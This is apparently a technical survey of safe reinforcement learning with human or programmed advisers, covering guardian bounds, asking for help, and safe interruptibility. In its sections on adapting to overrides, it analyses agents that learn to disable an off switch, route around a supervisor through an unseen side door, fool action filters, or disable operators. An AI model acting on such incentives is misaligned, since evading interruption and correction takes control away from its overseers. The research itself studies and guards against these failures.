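Most of the 31.8 comes from the term with K, which the theorem doesn't need. The assumption about the expert holds in every state, so the guarded agent's next step is unsafe with probability at most ε + ε/η, wherever its earlier actions have led. Summing over the discounted steps gives a limit of (ε + ε/η)/(1 − γ), or 2.1. If every action in a given state is either safe or unsafe, the guardian accepts at most ε/η = 0.02 unsafe actions there, which must mean none. Only takeovers can then be unsafe, and the limit drops to 0.1.

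The proof has a gap for continuous actions, such as the steering and acceleration used in the driving tests. One step assumes that the agent's probability density never exceeds 1, but a density can. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, and the expert has a density of 0.05 on an unsafe strip 0.02 wide. The expert steers into the strip with a probability of only 0.001, but a guardian with η = 0.05 accepts every action in it. An agent that always steers within the strip therefore acts unsafely at every step without triggering a takeover. If this happens in every state, V is 100, while the theorem's limit is about 22.

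Even where the proof holds, nobody can measure ε by watching an expert drive, because a test gives an average error rate over the states the expert visited, while ε has to cover the worst state. The expert in the driving tests collided 1.26 times per episode on average, and episodes lasted at most 1,500 steps, so ε was at least 0.00084. The tests give no upper limit on ε, and Peng and colleagues do not calculate the bound.

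The theorem is still a useful guide because it shows that a better expert and a stricter switch both lower the limit. In the experiments, weaker experts, with success rates of 60 and 30 per cent, did lead to more collisions during training. However, performance declined when a stricter switch (η above 0.05) left the agent less room to explore.

The main tests used the driving simulator MetaDrive, with a trained program as the expert. The agent learned for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. On new roads without the guardian, it reached its destination in 85 per cent of episodes and had 0.56 collisions per episode, compared with 86 per cent and 1.26 for the expert. The best constrained method in the comparison reached its destination in 65 per cent of episodes and had 2.21 collisions per episode.

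Li and colleagues replaced the program with a person who watches every step and takes over when necessary. Their bound therefore has an extra term, κ, for the human's failure to intervene when the agent proposes an unsafe action. (The published formula has ε² in its last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives ε.) The shortcut above removes that last term here too and leaves (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), where κ is the highest chance, in any state, that an unsafe action gets past the human. This bound doesn't require mistakes to be independent, because averages add even when events are related. But κ has to hold in every state and at all times. If the supervisor misses every unsafe action in just one state, κ is 1, and if the supervisor gets tired, κ is the miss rate at the end of the shift.

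### Traps and delegation

These methods require someone to check every action. Another approach lets the agent act alone most of the time and ask for help when it is unsure. The theory behind this approach covers a single run in which nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why the agent needs help. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, and action b leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second world is the same with a and b exchanged. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no learning algorithm does well in both. Theorists measure the failure as *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected total reward and that of the best policy.

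Kosoy adds a third option, delegation, in which an adviser chooses and carries out the action while the agent watches. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. The adviser may otherwise be mediocre. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes both how the world works and how the adviser behaves in it.
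2. At the start of each interval it picks a hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it treats the action as safe, since the adviser never enters a trap. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after each observation and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

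The agent can end up performing better than its adviser because it learns which of the adviser's safe actions yield the most reward. An agent that always delegated would not achieve this. For example, if all actions happen to be safe, an adviser who picks at random satisfies the conditions but gets little reward.

The agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proves that the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead therefore delegates about ten times as often in total and has a tenth of the regret. The guarantee is probabilistic, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis by bad luck. It also weakens as the number of hypotheses, N, grows. The limit on regret grows at least as fast as N^1.5, so going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 multiplies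 it by more than a thousand.

### Asking a mentor

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice, and nobody can give it a short list of hypotheses that is sure to include the true one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes neither a finite set of states nor such a list. At each step, the agent sees its situation, x, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, as in the calculation with 0.99. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs.

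An answer is only useful if it also tells the agent something about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*. If π_m is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Using the mentor's answer from a nearby situation adds little risk, and L limits how quickly the added risk grows with distance.

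The robot on the table shows what this requires. Suppose it always faces the edge and moves 0.005 units with each forward step, so a step is fatal if the edge is closer than that. If the mentor drives forward until the last safe moment, a tiny change in distance turns a safe answer into a fatal one, so no finite L is large enough. If the mentor always turns 0.05 units before the edge, the positions where the mentor drives forward are at least 0.045 units from those where driving forward is fatal, so an L of about 22 is enough. With this mentor, a robot never falls if it asks whenever it is more than 0.04 units from the nearest position where the mentor answered "forward".

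Local generalization alone does not make the general problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their construction represents situations as numbers from 0 to 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next.

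For instance, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001 per cent.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules of the form "turn if the edge is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, while the policies in the construction with 10,000 sections have a VC dimension of 10,000. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations aren't too concentrated in small regions. If an adversary picks the situations one by one,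 the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure. Local generalization is still necessary, because without it a single departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that no agent can avoid all such departures while asking few questions.

The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learner that keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice. The second part limits the damage from each departure by making the agent ask for help unless the mentor chose the intended action in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one. As the number of steps grows, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

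### When nothing can be undone

A robot can avoid catastrophe by only turning on the spot, so a useful guarantee must also cover reward. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to agents whose actions permanently change which states they can reach. They define regret by comparing the total rewards that the agent and the mentor earn over T steps from the same starting state. Some earlier definitions measure the agent only against what was still possible after its mistakes, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal from then on. Under the 2025 definition, the reward it misses at every remaining step counts as regret.

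The proof bounds the regret in reward by T + 1 times the earlier setting's bound on added catastrophe risk. This requires the risk bound to hold for every payoff function satisfying local generalization, which it does because the algorithm never uses payoffs. The total added risk goes to zero as T grows, so the regret in reward grows more slowly than T and the average loss per step goes to zero.

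The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension of the state. With n = 1 and T = 100 million, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about a million questions, or one every hundred steps. It departs from the mentor about 100 times, each time adding a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, for a total of at most about 0.01 × L.

The savings nearly vanish in higher dimensions. With n dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. For the robot on the table, with two coordinates and a heading, halving the share takes 256 times as many steps. The cars in MetaDrive observe 240 distance readings and several other values. With 240 dimensions, halving the share would take about 10^145 times as many steps. These figures come from an upper limit, so a real agent might need fewer questions, but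 Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs perfect measurements of how similar two states are, and detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is an open problem.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a more practical method. The agent learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. The method suits a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table, since a person can put the object back, but it doesn't help if the robot itself has fallen and broken.

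The methods with guarantees make quite different demands on the human:

| Method | Who decides that help is needed | What the human or expert must be able to do | May one error be fatal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A switch, at every step | Act safely with high probability in every state, and give a probability for each proposal | The bound counts errors but does not rule out a fatal one |
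| Li and colleagues | The human, at every step | Recognise unsafe proposals in time, and act safely | As above |
| Kosoy | The agent | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The agent | Show one action, which need not be the best | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The agent | Show one action, which need not be the best | Yes |

In the last two rows, the agent does only about as well as the mentor. If the mentor drives off the table, the theorems allow the agent to do the same.

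### What directed policy gradient would need

None of these theorems applies to directed policy gradient. The general scheme for advice-taking systems that Najar and Chetouani reproduce begins with "requesting or receiving the advice", and directed policy gradient only receives it. The method also has no bound for a fallible adviser. It completely excludes actions with zero weight, but this protects the robot only when the adviser assigns the zeros correctly.

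A simple bound would need three assumptions:

1. The robot meets at most M states during training in which some action is unsafe.
2. In each of them, the adviser leaves an unsafe action possible with a probability of at most κ, whether through silence, a late reaction or a wrong directive.
3. The robot can have an accident only by taking an unsafe action in one of these states.

The chance of at least one accident is then at most Mκ, even if the adviser's mistakes are related. For M = 1,000 and κ = 0.01, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent with the same M requires κ = 0.00001. Soft advice leaves every action possible, so its κ is 1.

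Proving a sharper bound would require showing that the robot becomes less likely to choose the unsafe action when the adviser errs. There is little reason to expect this, because the learning rule does not update the preference for a blocked action.

A designer could use the mentor's earlier answers to build a mask that also determines when the robot asks. An action would get a weight of 1 if the mentor chose it in some state within distance r of the current one, and 0 otherwise. The robot would ask if every action had a weight of 0. Under local generalization, each step adds a risk of at most L × r, so T steps add at most T × L × r. For this total to go to zero as T grows, r has to shrink faster than 1/T. Covering even a one-dimensional range of states at that spacing can take more than T questions, so the robot might have to ask at every step.

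The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues avoids this because it imitates the mentor and rarely deviates. A policy gradient agent is trained to increase reward, and no theorem limits how often it would depart from the mentor's choice. A bound for directed policy gradient would have to assume such a limit, or assume a mentor who always leaves a known margin, like the one who turns 0.05 units before the edge.

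## How learners adapt to being overridden

Overriding an agent in one state can change what it learns to do in other states. If the override reduces the agent's reward, some learning rules teach the agent to avoid the state where it happens, while others leave its plans unchanged. The better response depends on whether the adviser is right and how long they will stay.

### A bad directive in two states

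In their 2018 paper, Plisnier and colleagues compare learning rules on a task with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions in each:

| State | Action a1 | Action a2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Earns 1 and ends the episode | Earns 0 and leads to s2 |
| s2 | Earns 10 and ends the episode | Loses 10 and ends the episode |

Without advice, the best plan is a2 followed by a1, which earns 10. Now a faulty adviser issues a directive that forces a2 in s2. Without discounting, the three learning rules judge action a2 in s1 as follows:

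- Q-learning adds the value of the best next action, so Q(s1, a2) = 0 + max(10, −10) = 10. This beats the 1 point for a1, so the agent goes to s2 and loses 10 points every time.
- SARSA adds the value of the next action actually taken, so Q(s1, a2) = 0 − 10 = −10, and the agent learns to take a1.
- Policy gradient compares returns, which are 1 after a1 and −10 after a2, so it also learns to take a1.

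The policy gradient agent in this example obeys the directive whenever it is in s2, although Plisnier and colleagues discuss the example under the heading "Ignoring phony advice". The agent learns to avoid s2 and earns 1 point, when 10 would be available without the adviser. SARSA does the same, so the example shows a weakness of Q-learning rather than a special strength of policy gradient.

The result for Q-learning also depends on the agent having tried a1 in s2. If all values start at zero and the directive is in force from the first step, the agent never observes that a1 earns 10 there. The best value in s2 is then the initial zero, which is less than 1, so Q-learning avoids s2 as well.

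If the directive comes with probability q and the agent otherwise takes a1 in s2, going to s2 earns 10 − 20q on average. SARSA and policy gradient should then avoid s2 only if q is above 0.45, whereas Q-learning goes there for any q below 1.

A directive can reduce an agent's reward even after the adviser leaves. Because a directive produces no update in the state where it applies, a directed policy gradient agent that began with equal preferences in s2 still has them at that point. Those preferences make s2 worth 0 on average, so the agent continues to prefer the 1 point in s1. It recovers only if it still visits s2 often enough to learn that a1 is better there. A Q-learning agent that has already learned this earns 10 as soon as the directive stops.

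### When the directive is right

The same rewards can also occur when the supervisor is right to intervene. Suppose s2 is a passage where people work. The reward function gives a robot 10 for driving through at full speed and -10 for waiting, because the designer rewarded speed and forgot about the people. The supervisor correctly makes the robot wait. SARSA and policy gradient again learn to avoid s2, this time because the supervisor makes the robot wait there.

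This is harmless if the only alternative is to stay in s1 and earn 1 point. But suppose the robot can also enter the passage through a side door that the supervisor can't see, losing 3 points. It then drives through at full speed and earns 7 overall. Policy gradient learns to use the side door, since 7 is more than either 1 or −10. With Q-learning, the robot still values the supervised entrance at 10, so it goes there and the supervisor stops it.

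An agent can also learn to depend on overrides. Suppose a helpful teacher always forces a1 in s2. Directed policy gradient learns to go to s2, where it earns 10, but its preferences between the actions in s2 stay equal. After the teacher leaves, it earns 0 there on average, less than if it had stayed in s1. Q-learning learns from the forced action that a1 earns 10, so it keeps choosing a1 without the teacher.

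### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) argue in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that an agent should learn neither to avoid overrides nor to seek them. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although the designer still considers the outdoor work more important.

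They describe an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here I(s) is the probability that the operator's scheme triggers an interruption in state s, π_INT is the policy that takes over, and θ is the probability that the agent complies. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, under any interruption scheme, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy π approaches the policy that would be best if there were no further interruptions. The definition therefore does not depend on how much reward the agent receives while people are interrupting it.

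An agent that maximises its actual return can fail this test. In a small example by Orseau and Armstrong, the best uninterrupted plan has a discounted return of 2, but it passes through a state where interruptions occur. Another plan avoids that state and has a return of 1.8. If the agent complies with at least half of the interruptions, the first plan's return drops to at most 1.75. The return maximiser therefore chooses the second plan and is never interrupted again. It fails the test because, in a world without interruptions, its plan would return 0.2 less than the best one.

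Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This condition makes the agent less safe during learning, because θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, has to stay below 1. They prove that a schedule of θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still disregard about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share but slows exploration.

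The proof of indifference requires the learner to try every action, which for a robot at the edge of a table means sometimes driving off. A hard safety guarantee rules this out. If a backup controller always stops the robot from driving over the edge, the theorem does not apply, and Q-learning's behavior depends on its initial values.

SARSA fails the test because it learns the value of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating with a next action sampled from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced a different one. In the two-state task, this version of SARSA learns the same value of 10 as Q-learning once its policy favors a1 in s2. They leave open whether policy-search methods, including Williams's policy gradient, can be fixed as easily.

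Their definition has been influential in AI safety because of concern that a very capable agent might resist being switched off. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the property as one part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building agents that let their makers correct them. Orseau and Armstrong show that even an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. No real computer could run that agent, so the result shows only that great learning ability does not by itself rule out indifference to interruption.

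### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem to any rule that changes an agent's actions. Their model adds one function to the usual states, actions and rewards:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its own policy is π. If the action is not modified, it equals π(a | s). The first example sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest, as the mask in directed policy gradient does. The function can also represent a broken motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

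Methods that agree in an ordinary task can learn different policies in this model. Langlois and Everitt distinguish four cases:

- Direct reward maximisers find the policy with the highest return after modification. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that score well, are an example.
- Q-learning finds the best policy for the unmodified task, whether or not overrides occur.
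- *Virtual SARSA* samples the next action in its update from the agent's own policy and also ignores modifications. This is the same repair that Orseau and Armstrong proposed.
- *Empirical SARSA* uses the next action that the agent actually executed. It accounts for overrides at later steps but ignores one at the current step.

Empirical SARSA may have no stable solution. In one counterexample, the override occurs only if the agent chooses a certain action with probability 1. That action is the best choice at any lower probability, but the override makes it worse than another action, so the agent can never settle on a policy.

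The convergence proofs for Q-learning and virtual SARSA require every action to occur infinitely often in every state. Random exploration alone can't ensure this, because the supervisor may override exploratory actions too.

Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways an agent may adapt. It can move to states where overrides matter less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. They call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also change its policy so that the override has less effect in the current state, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. As an example of what can go wrong, they cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained action filter. Reward maximisers have both incentives, empirical SARSA has only the first, and Q-learning and virtual SARSA have neither.

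### The off switch and the whisky

Two small grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) test these predictions. In both, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

In Off-Switch, the route to the goal passes through a cell that has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. A button elsewhere disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 if nothing stops the agent, while the route via the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. A frozen agent ends with −100, so the direct route earns −29 on average. A reward maximiser therefore gains 67 points on average by pressing the button. The designers consider this unsafe because they want the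 agent to be indifferent to interruptions.

In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky stands on the direct route to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points, but from then on 90 per cent of the agent's actions are random, so it rarely reaches the gold quickly. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask, which requires it to consider how its actions will be modified later.

Langlois and Everitt ran four learners on both tasks, with a smaller grid for the whisky:

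| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The learners that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore changes to their actions in both tasks. Q-learning, for example, chooses actions as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold after drinking. The other two learners account for these changes, so they avoid the whisky and press the button.

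Each learner's final policies agreed across repeated runs, although virtual SARSA became less stable late in training on Off-Switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to its fixed learning rate. The whisky result comes from a task they designed to make the penalty for drinking clear. The random actions after drinking lead away from the gold, because an agent on a small grid could otherwise reach it by accident.

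These results contradict the earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, who attributed the difference to whether the learner was on-policy or off-policy. Virtual SARSA is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so which next action the update uses matters more.

How an agent responds to being overridden also depends on which action it records at the current step. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, an extended neural-network version of Q-learning, left the off switch alone, but only after they changed their program so that it learned from the executed action instead of the one it had proposed. If an agent learns from the proposed action, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning accounts for it.

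A designer can get both tasks right by having Q-learning record proposed actions at the whisky, so that it avoids the whisky, and executed actions at the off switch, so that it leaves the switch alone. But the designer has to decide in advance which modifications the agent should learn about. Langlois and Everitt add that this works only if the modification depends on the agent's policy in the current state, and not, for example, on a supervisor's inspection of what the agent would do elsewhere.

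Recent tests of language-model agents apply the same two standards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still defines indifference to interruption as the safe behaviour in Off-Switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* uses both tasks and treats the detour around the whisky as safe.

### Where directed policy gradient fits

Langlois and Everitt did not run a policy gradient method on either grid, so placing directed policy gradient in their classification requires inference. Its advised policy is what they call a modified policy, with the product rule as P_A. The method updates the agent's parameters in the direction that increases the return of that advised policy, so it belongs with the reward maximisers, although it may stop at a local optimum.

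If this is right, directed policy gradient has both adversarial incentives. It has the state incentive because the reward lost to an override lowers the return of the steps that led there, as in the example with s1 and s2. It has the policy incentive when the advice is soft, because the agent can outweigh fixed weights by strengthening its own preference. A directive removes the policy incentive in the state where it applies, since no preference can change the executed action, but the state incentive remains.

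Results from a related method support the first half of this inference. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic, on Off-Switch, and it learned to press the button. They did not run it on Whisky-Gold, where the whisky affects a kind of random exploration that A2C doesn't use.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, in one additional experiment with a single decision. The three actions earned 1, 0 and −1, and the environment reversed the agent's preferences, mostly executing actions to which the agent gave low probability. REINFORCE earned −0.54 on average, the lowest result. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA earned −0.46, while the evolution strategy earned 0.55 by giving the worst action the highest probability.

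The experiment doesn't show that directed policy gradient would also do badly, because the learners in it had no formula for how the environment changed their probabilities. Directed policy gradient is given the advice and computes its update from the probabilities of the executed actions. If it were given the reversing rule in the same way, its update would increase the return after modification, as the evolution strategy did. But the experiment shows that ordinary policy gradient can't simply be classed as a reward maximiser when something changes its actions.

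### When should an agent adapt?

Adaptation is useful if the override is permanent. A robot with a broken motor should plan routes it can still drive, and a robot with a permanent backup controller should plan routes the controller allows. With a permanent bad directive in s2, an adaptive agent earns 1,000 points in 1,000 episodes, while an indifferent agent that believes s2 is worth 10 loses 10,000.

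Adaptation can also make supervision easier. If overrides near the edge of a table delay the robot, it learns through policy gradient to stay away from the edge, and the supervisor has fewer dangerous moments to catch. An indifferent robot may keep returning to the edge and need the supervisor to intervene every time.

Indifference is better when the supervisor is present only during training. For example, a self-driving car whose safety driver sometimes takes the wheel should learn a policy for driving without the safety driver. Indifference is also better when the supervisor is right but the reward function is wrong, as in the passage where people work, because adapting helps the agent get around the correction.

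Avoiding the edge and avoiding the supervisor produce the same policy gradient update if their returns are the same. A designer can separate the two only by controlling where overrides happen. If a backup controller acts in every dangerous state, the robot has no unsupervised route to exploit, so it mostly learns to avoid the danger itself. But if a person watches only one of two dangerous passages, the robot can learn to use the other.

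Orseau and Armstrong mention the case of a robot that an operator switches off every night at two o'clock. The robot should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand, so it has to learn when the interruptions happen without learning to prevent them. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### Making policy gradient indifferent

Leaving interrupted steps out of the training data is not enough. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted episodes is likely to create a new bias. For example, if a supervisor interrupts only the trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make the route look better than it is.

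*Enter the Matrix* (2017) raises a related objection to turning learning off when someone presses the button. If this ends the learning episode, the agent still collects less reward than it would have without the interruption. It can therefore learn to lock a door or disable the operator because this makes episodes longer, even if it has no information about the button. The paper proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps acting and collecting reward while the operator controls the real robot. This prevents the loss of reward, but the simulation has to resemble the real task closely enough for the agent to learn the right values.

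Another remedy is to give the agent extra reward equal to what it loses when overridden, an idea that Orseau and Armstrong trace to work by Armstrong in 2015. In the task with two states, the directive turns a reward of 10 into a loss of 10, so the compensation has to be 20. Going to s2 is then worth 10 again, and directed policy gradient would no longer avoid it. But the designer has to know how much reward the override takes away. Compensation of 25 would make going to s2 worth 15, giving the agent a reason to seek overrides.

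A critic could estimate what the learned policy would have earned without the override, and the agent could use this estimate in place of the rewards that followed, though this is untested for directed policy gradient. The critic would need experience of the unadvised policy in the overridden states, and a permanent directive prevents the agent from gathering it. The update would also no longer follow the gradient of the advised return, so the usual proof that directed policy gradient learns correctly would not cover it.

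### Recovering after an override

An agent also has to act well when it gets control back. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with simulated drones, using Langlois and Everitt's model. Each drone has to cross a 20 by 20 metre area with ten other moving aircraft. It sees them only intermittently, so its neural network has a memory of earlier observations. The network continues to update this memory during an override, but the observations come from manoeuvres that somebody else chose.

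The drones learn with PPO. When a supervisor overrides an action, the learning rule sets the advantage of the drone's unexecuted proposal to zero, so that proposal is neither reinforced nor discouraged. The critic still learns from the rewards that follow, so any reward lost through an override can affect how the drone learns to make earlier choices. The same is true of a directive in directed policy gradient.

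Conrad and colleagues ran each test flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. With an ordinary memory, 15 per cent of drones collided after regaining control although their uninterrupted counterparts did not. The researchers then put an interrupted drone's memory into an uninterrupted drone to separate the effect of memory from that of position. This alone increased the collision rate by 4.6 per cent. Clearing the memory at the end of the override made the problem worse, because it also removed useful information about the other aircraft.

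One long override caused more failures than several short ones of the same total length. When the supervisor took over for 20 steps in a row (two seconds), 48 per cent of otherwise successful flights failed. When the 20 steps were split into four separate periods, about 30 per cent failed.

The remedy was to add two inputs to the network, the action it last proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Conrad and colleagues tested three network designs with these inputs. The collision rate after overrides fell from 15 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent, and performance without overrides did not decline. Directed policy gradient lacks these inputs, because the advice only multiplies its network's output. Its original network has no memory that an override could disturb, but a version for tasks with incomplete observations would need memory.

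These drones had little opportunity to learn to avoid supervision. During training, overrides began at random times, so no route could make them less frequent. In some tests after training, overrides began when another aircraft came within two metres. Drones trained with such overrides could learn to keep their distance from other aircraft, which would be useful, or to avoid whatever else triggers the supervisor.

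## Experiments with simulated advisers

All the results in the 2018 and 2019 papers on directed policy gradient come from simulations in which a program gives the advice. They show how quickly the agent earns high returns, but not how many accidents it has during training. Studies of two related methods did count accidents. One tested probabilistic logic shields in three games, and the other tested an agent that asks a simulated parent for help in unfamiliar surroundings.

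### A teacher in five rooms

The first test used Five Rooms, the 2018 grid of 29 by 27 cells. The agent has to find its way from the top left corner to the bottom right, through doors one cell wide between the rooms. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 points per step, so the best route, which takes 54 steps, earns 94.6 points.

The agent chooses among five macro-actions, one for each of the four doors and one for the goal. A macro-action takes the agent straight to its destination if that destination is within reach of the current room, and otherwise moves it to a random neighbouring cell. The grid has no dangerous cells and the worst outcome is a wasted episode, so the test can't show whether advice protects an agent.

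Plisnier and colleagues based their simulated teacher on a small sample of people giving advice to a learner. Before each choice, the teacher issued advice with probability L, always as a directive to take one macro-action. A second setting controlled how often the advice was right, and wrong advice always directed the agent towards the middle left room, away from the direct route. For comparison, another program evaluated each choice after the agent made it, adding 0 to the reward if the choice was correct and −5 if it was wrong.

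Both programs intervened at 5 per cent of decisions, or about 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes. Early in training, the agent with human-style rewards did no better than an agent without help (p = 0.419), while the advised agent earned much higher returns (p = 0.0014). By the end, the agent with rewards did slightly better than the one without help (p = 0.007), and the advised agent was still ahead of both (p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹). These p-values are difficult to assess because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the statistical test.

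The two programs' interventions also differed in effect, even though they were equal in number. A score of 0 leaves the reward unchanged, so the second program affected learning only when the agent had chosen wrongly, whereas a correct directive always moves the agent along the route.

The result fits the theory. At this rate the agent made about 20 choices per episode and received one directive. The directive produces no update itself, but it can raise the returns of the free choices that came before it.

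### The 700 pieces of advice

In the second test, the teachers helped constantly at first and then stopped. One teacher advised the agent at every decision until it had given 700 pieces of advice. The other judged every choice until it had given 10,000 punishments, which required watching many more than 10,000 steps because correct choices did not count. The advised agent eventually caught up with the punished one and finished slightly ahead. Plisnier and colleagues conclude that reward shaping needs an order of magnitude more human effort than advice.

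This result is hard to reconcile with the learning rule. All 700 pieces of advice were directives, so the gradient was zero at each of those choices. In the first test the agent could learn from its free choices, but here it had none until the advice ran out. A teacher who is always right leads the agent to the goal in at most five choices, so 700 pieces of advice last at least 140 episodes. After those episodes the network should still have had its initial parameters.

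Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper, which proves that the gradient is zero, explains how the agent benefited. There are at least three possibilities:

- The program may have computed the update from the learned policy instead of the advised policy. This is normally an error, but when a perfect teacher makes every choice, the returns are positive and the faulty update simply trains the agent to imitate the teacher.
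- The program may have added a tiny constant to the denominator of the product rule to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient would then be tiny instead of zero, and would favour the advised action. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales gradients, so even a tiny one can produce steps of normal size.
- The teacher may have stayed silent at some decisions, despite the stated availability of 100 per cent.

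These are conjectures. Until someone repeats the experiment, the first test is better evidence for the published method than the comparison of 700 with 10,000.

### The table, with and without the right gradient

The 2019 paper returned to a hazardous task, the table on which a robot earns 100 points for docking and loses 50 for falling. Plisnier and colleagues compared three agents. The first learned without advice. The second had two advisers that replaced its actions, the backup policy at the edges and the heuristic near the charger, and it computed its updates from its learned policy alone. The third had the same two advisers and used directed policy gradient.

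The agent without advice learned slowly. Directed policy gradient also did better than naive overriding, which supports the argument that the gradient must account for the advice. The evidence for this comparison is learning curves, with no table of results or significance test.

The curves show returns, and the paper does not report how many times any robot fell. The number of falls can't be worked out from the returns, because with these rewards an average of 40 could come from a robot that docks in 40 per cent of episodes and never falls, or from one that docks in 60 per cent and falls in the other 40 per cent.

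Counting falls would probably not have distinguished the two advised agents, because the backup policy intervened in the same states for both and makes the robot turn regardless of what the agent has learned. If it works as described, neither robot falls. The difference between their returns is therefore a difference in learning, while the agent without advice may have had a lower return because it fell, failed to find the charger, or both.

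The heuristic probably contributed a good deal. To dock, the robot must be within 0.05 units of the centre in each direction and within 0.3 radians of the correct heading. A robot that arrived facing a random direction would be aligned about one time in ten. The heuristic turns the robot until it docks, so the robot only has to find the charger. Plisnier and colleagues did not test the backup policy and the heuristic separately, or the trained robot without them. Directives produce no updates where they apply, so the robot had no direct training in avoiding edges or making the final turn.

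### A critic and an old policy as advisers

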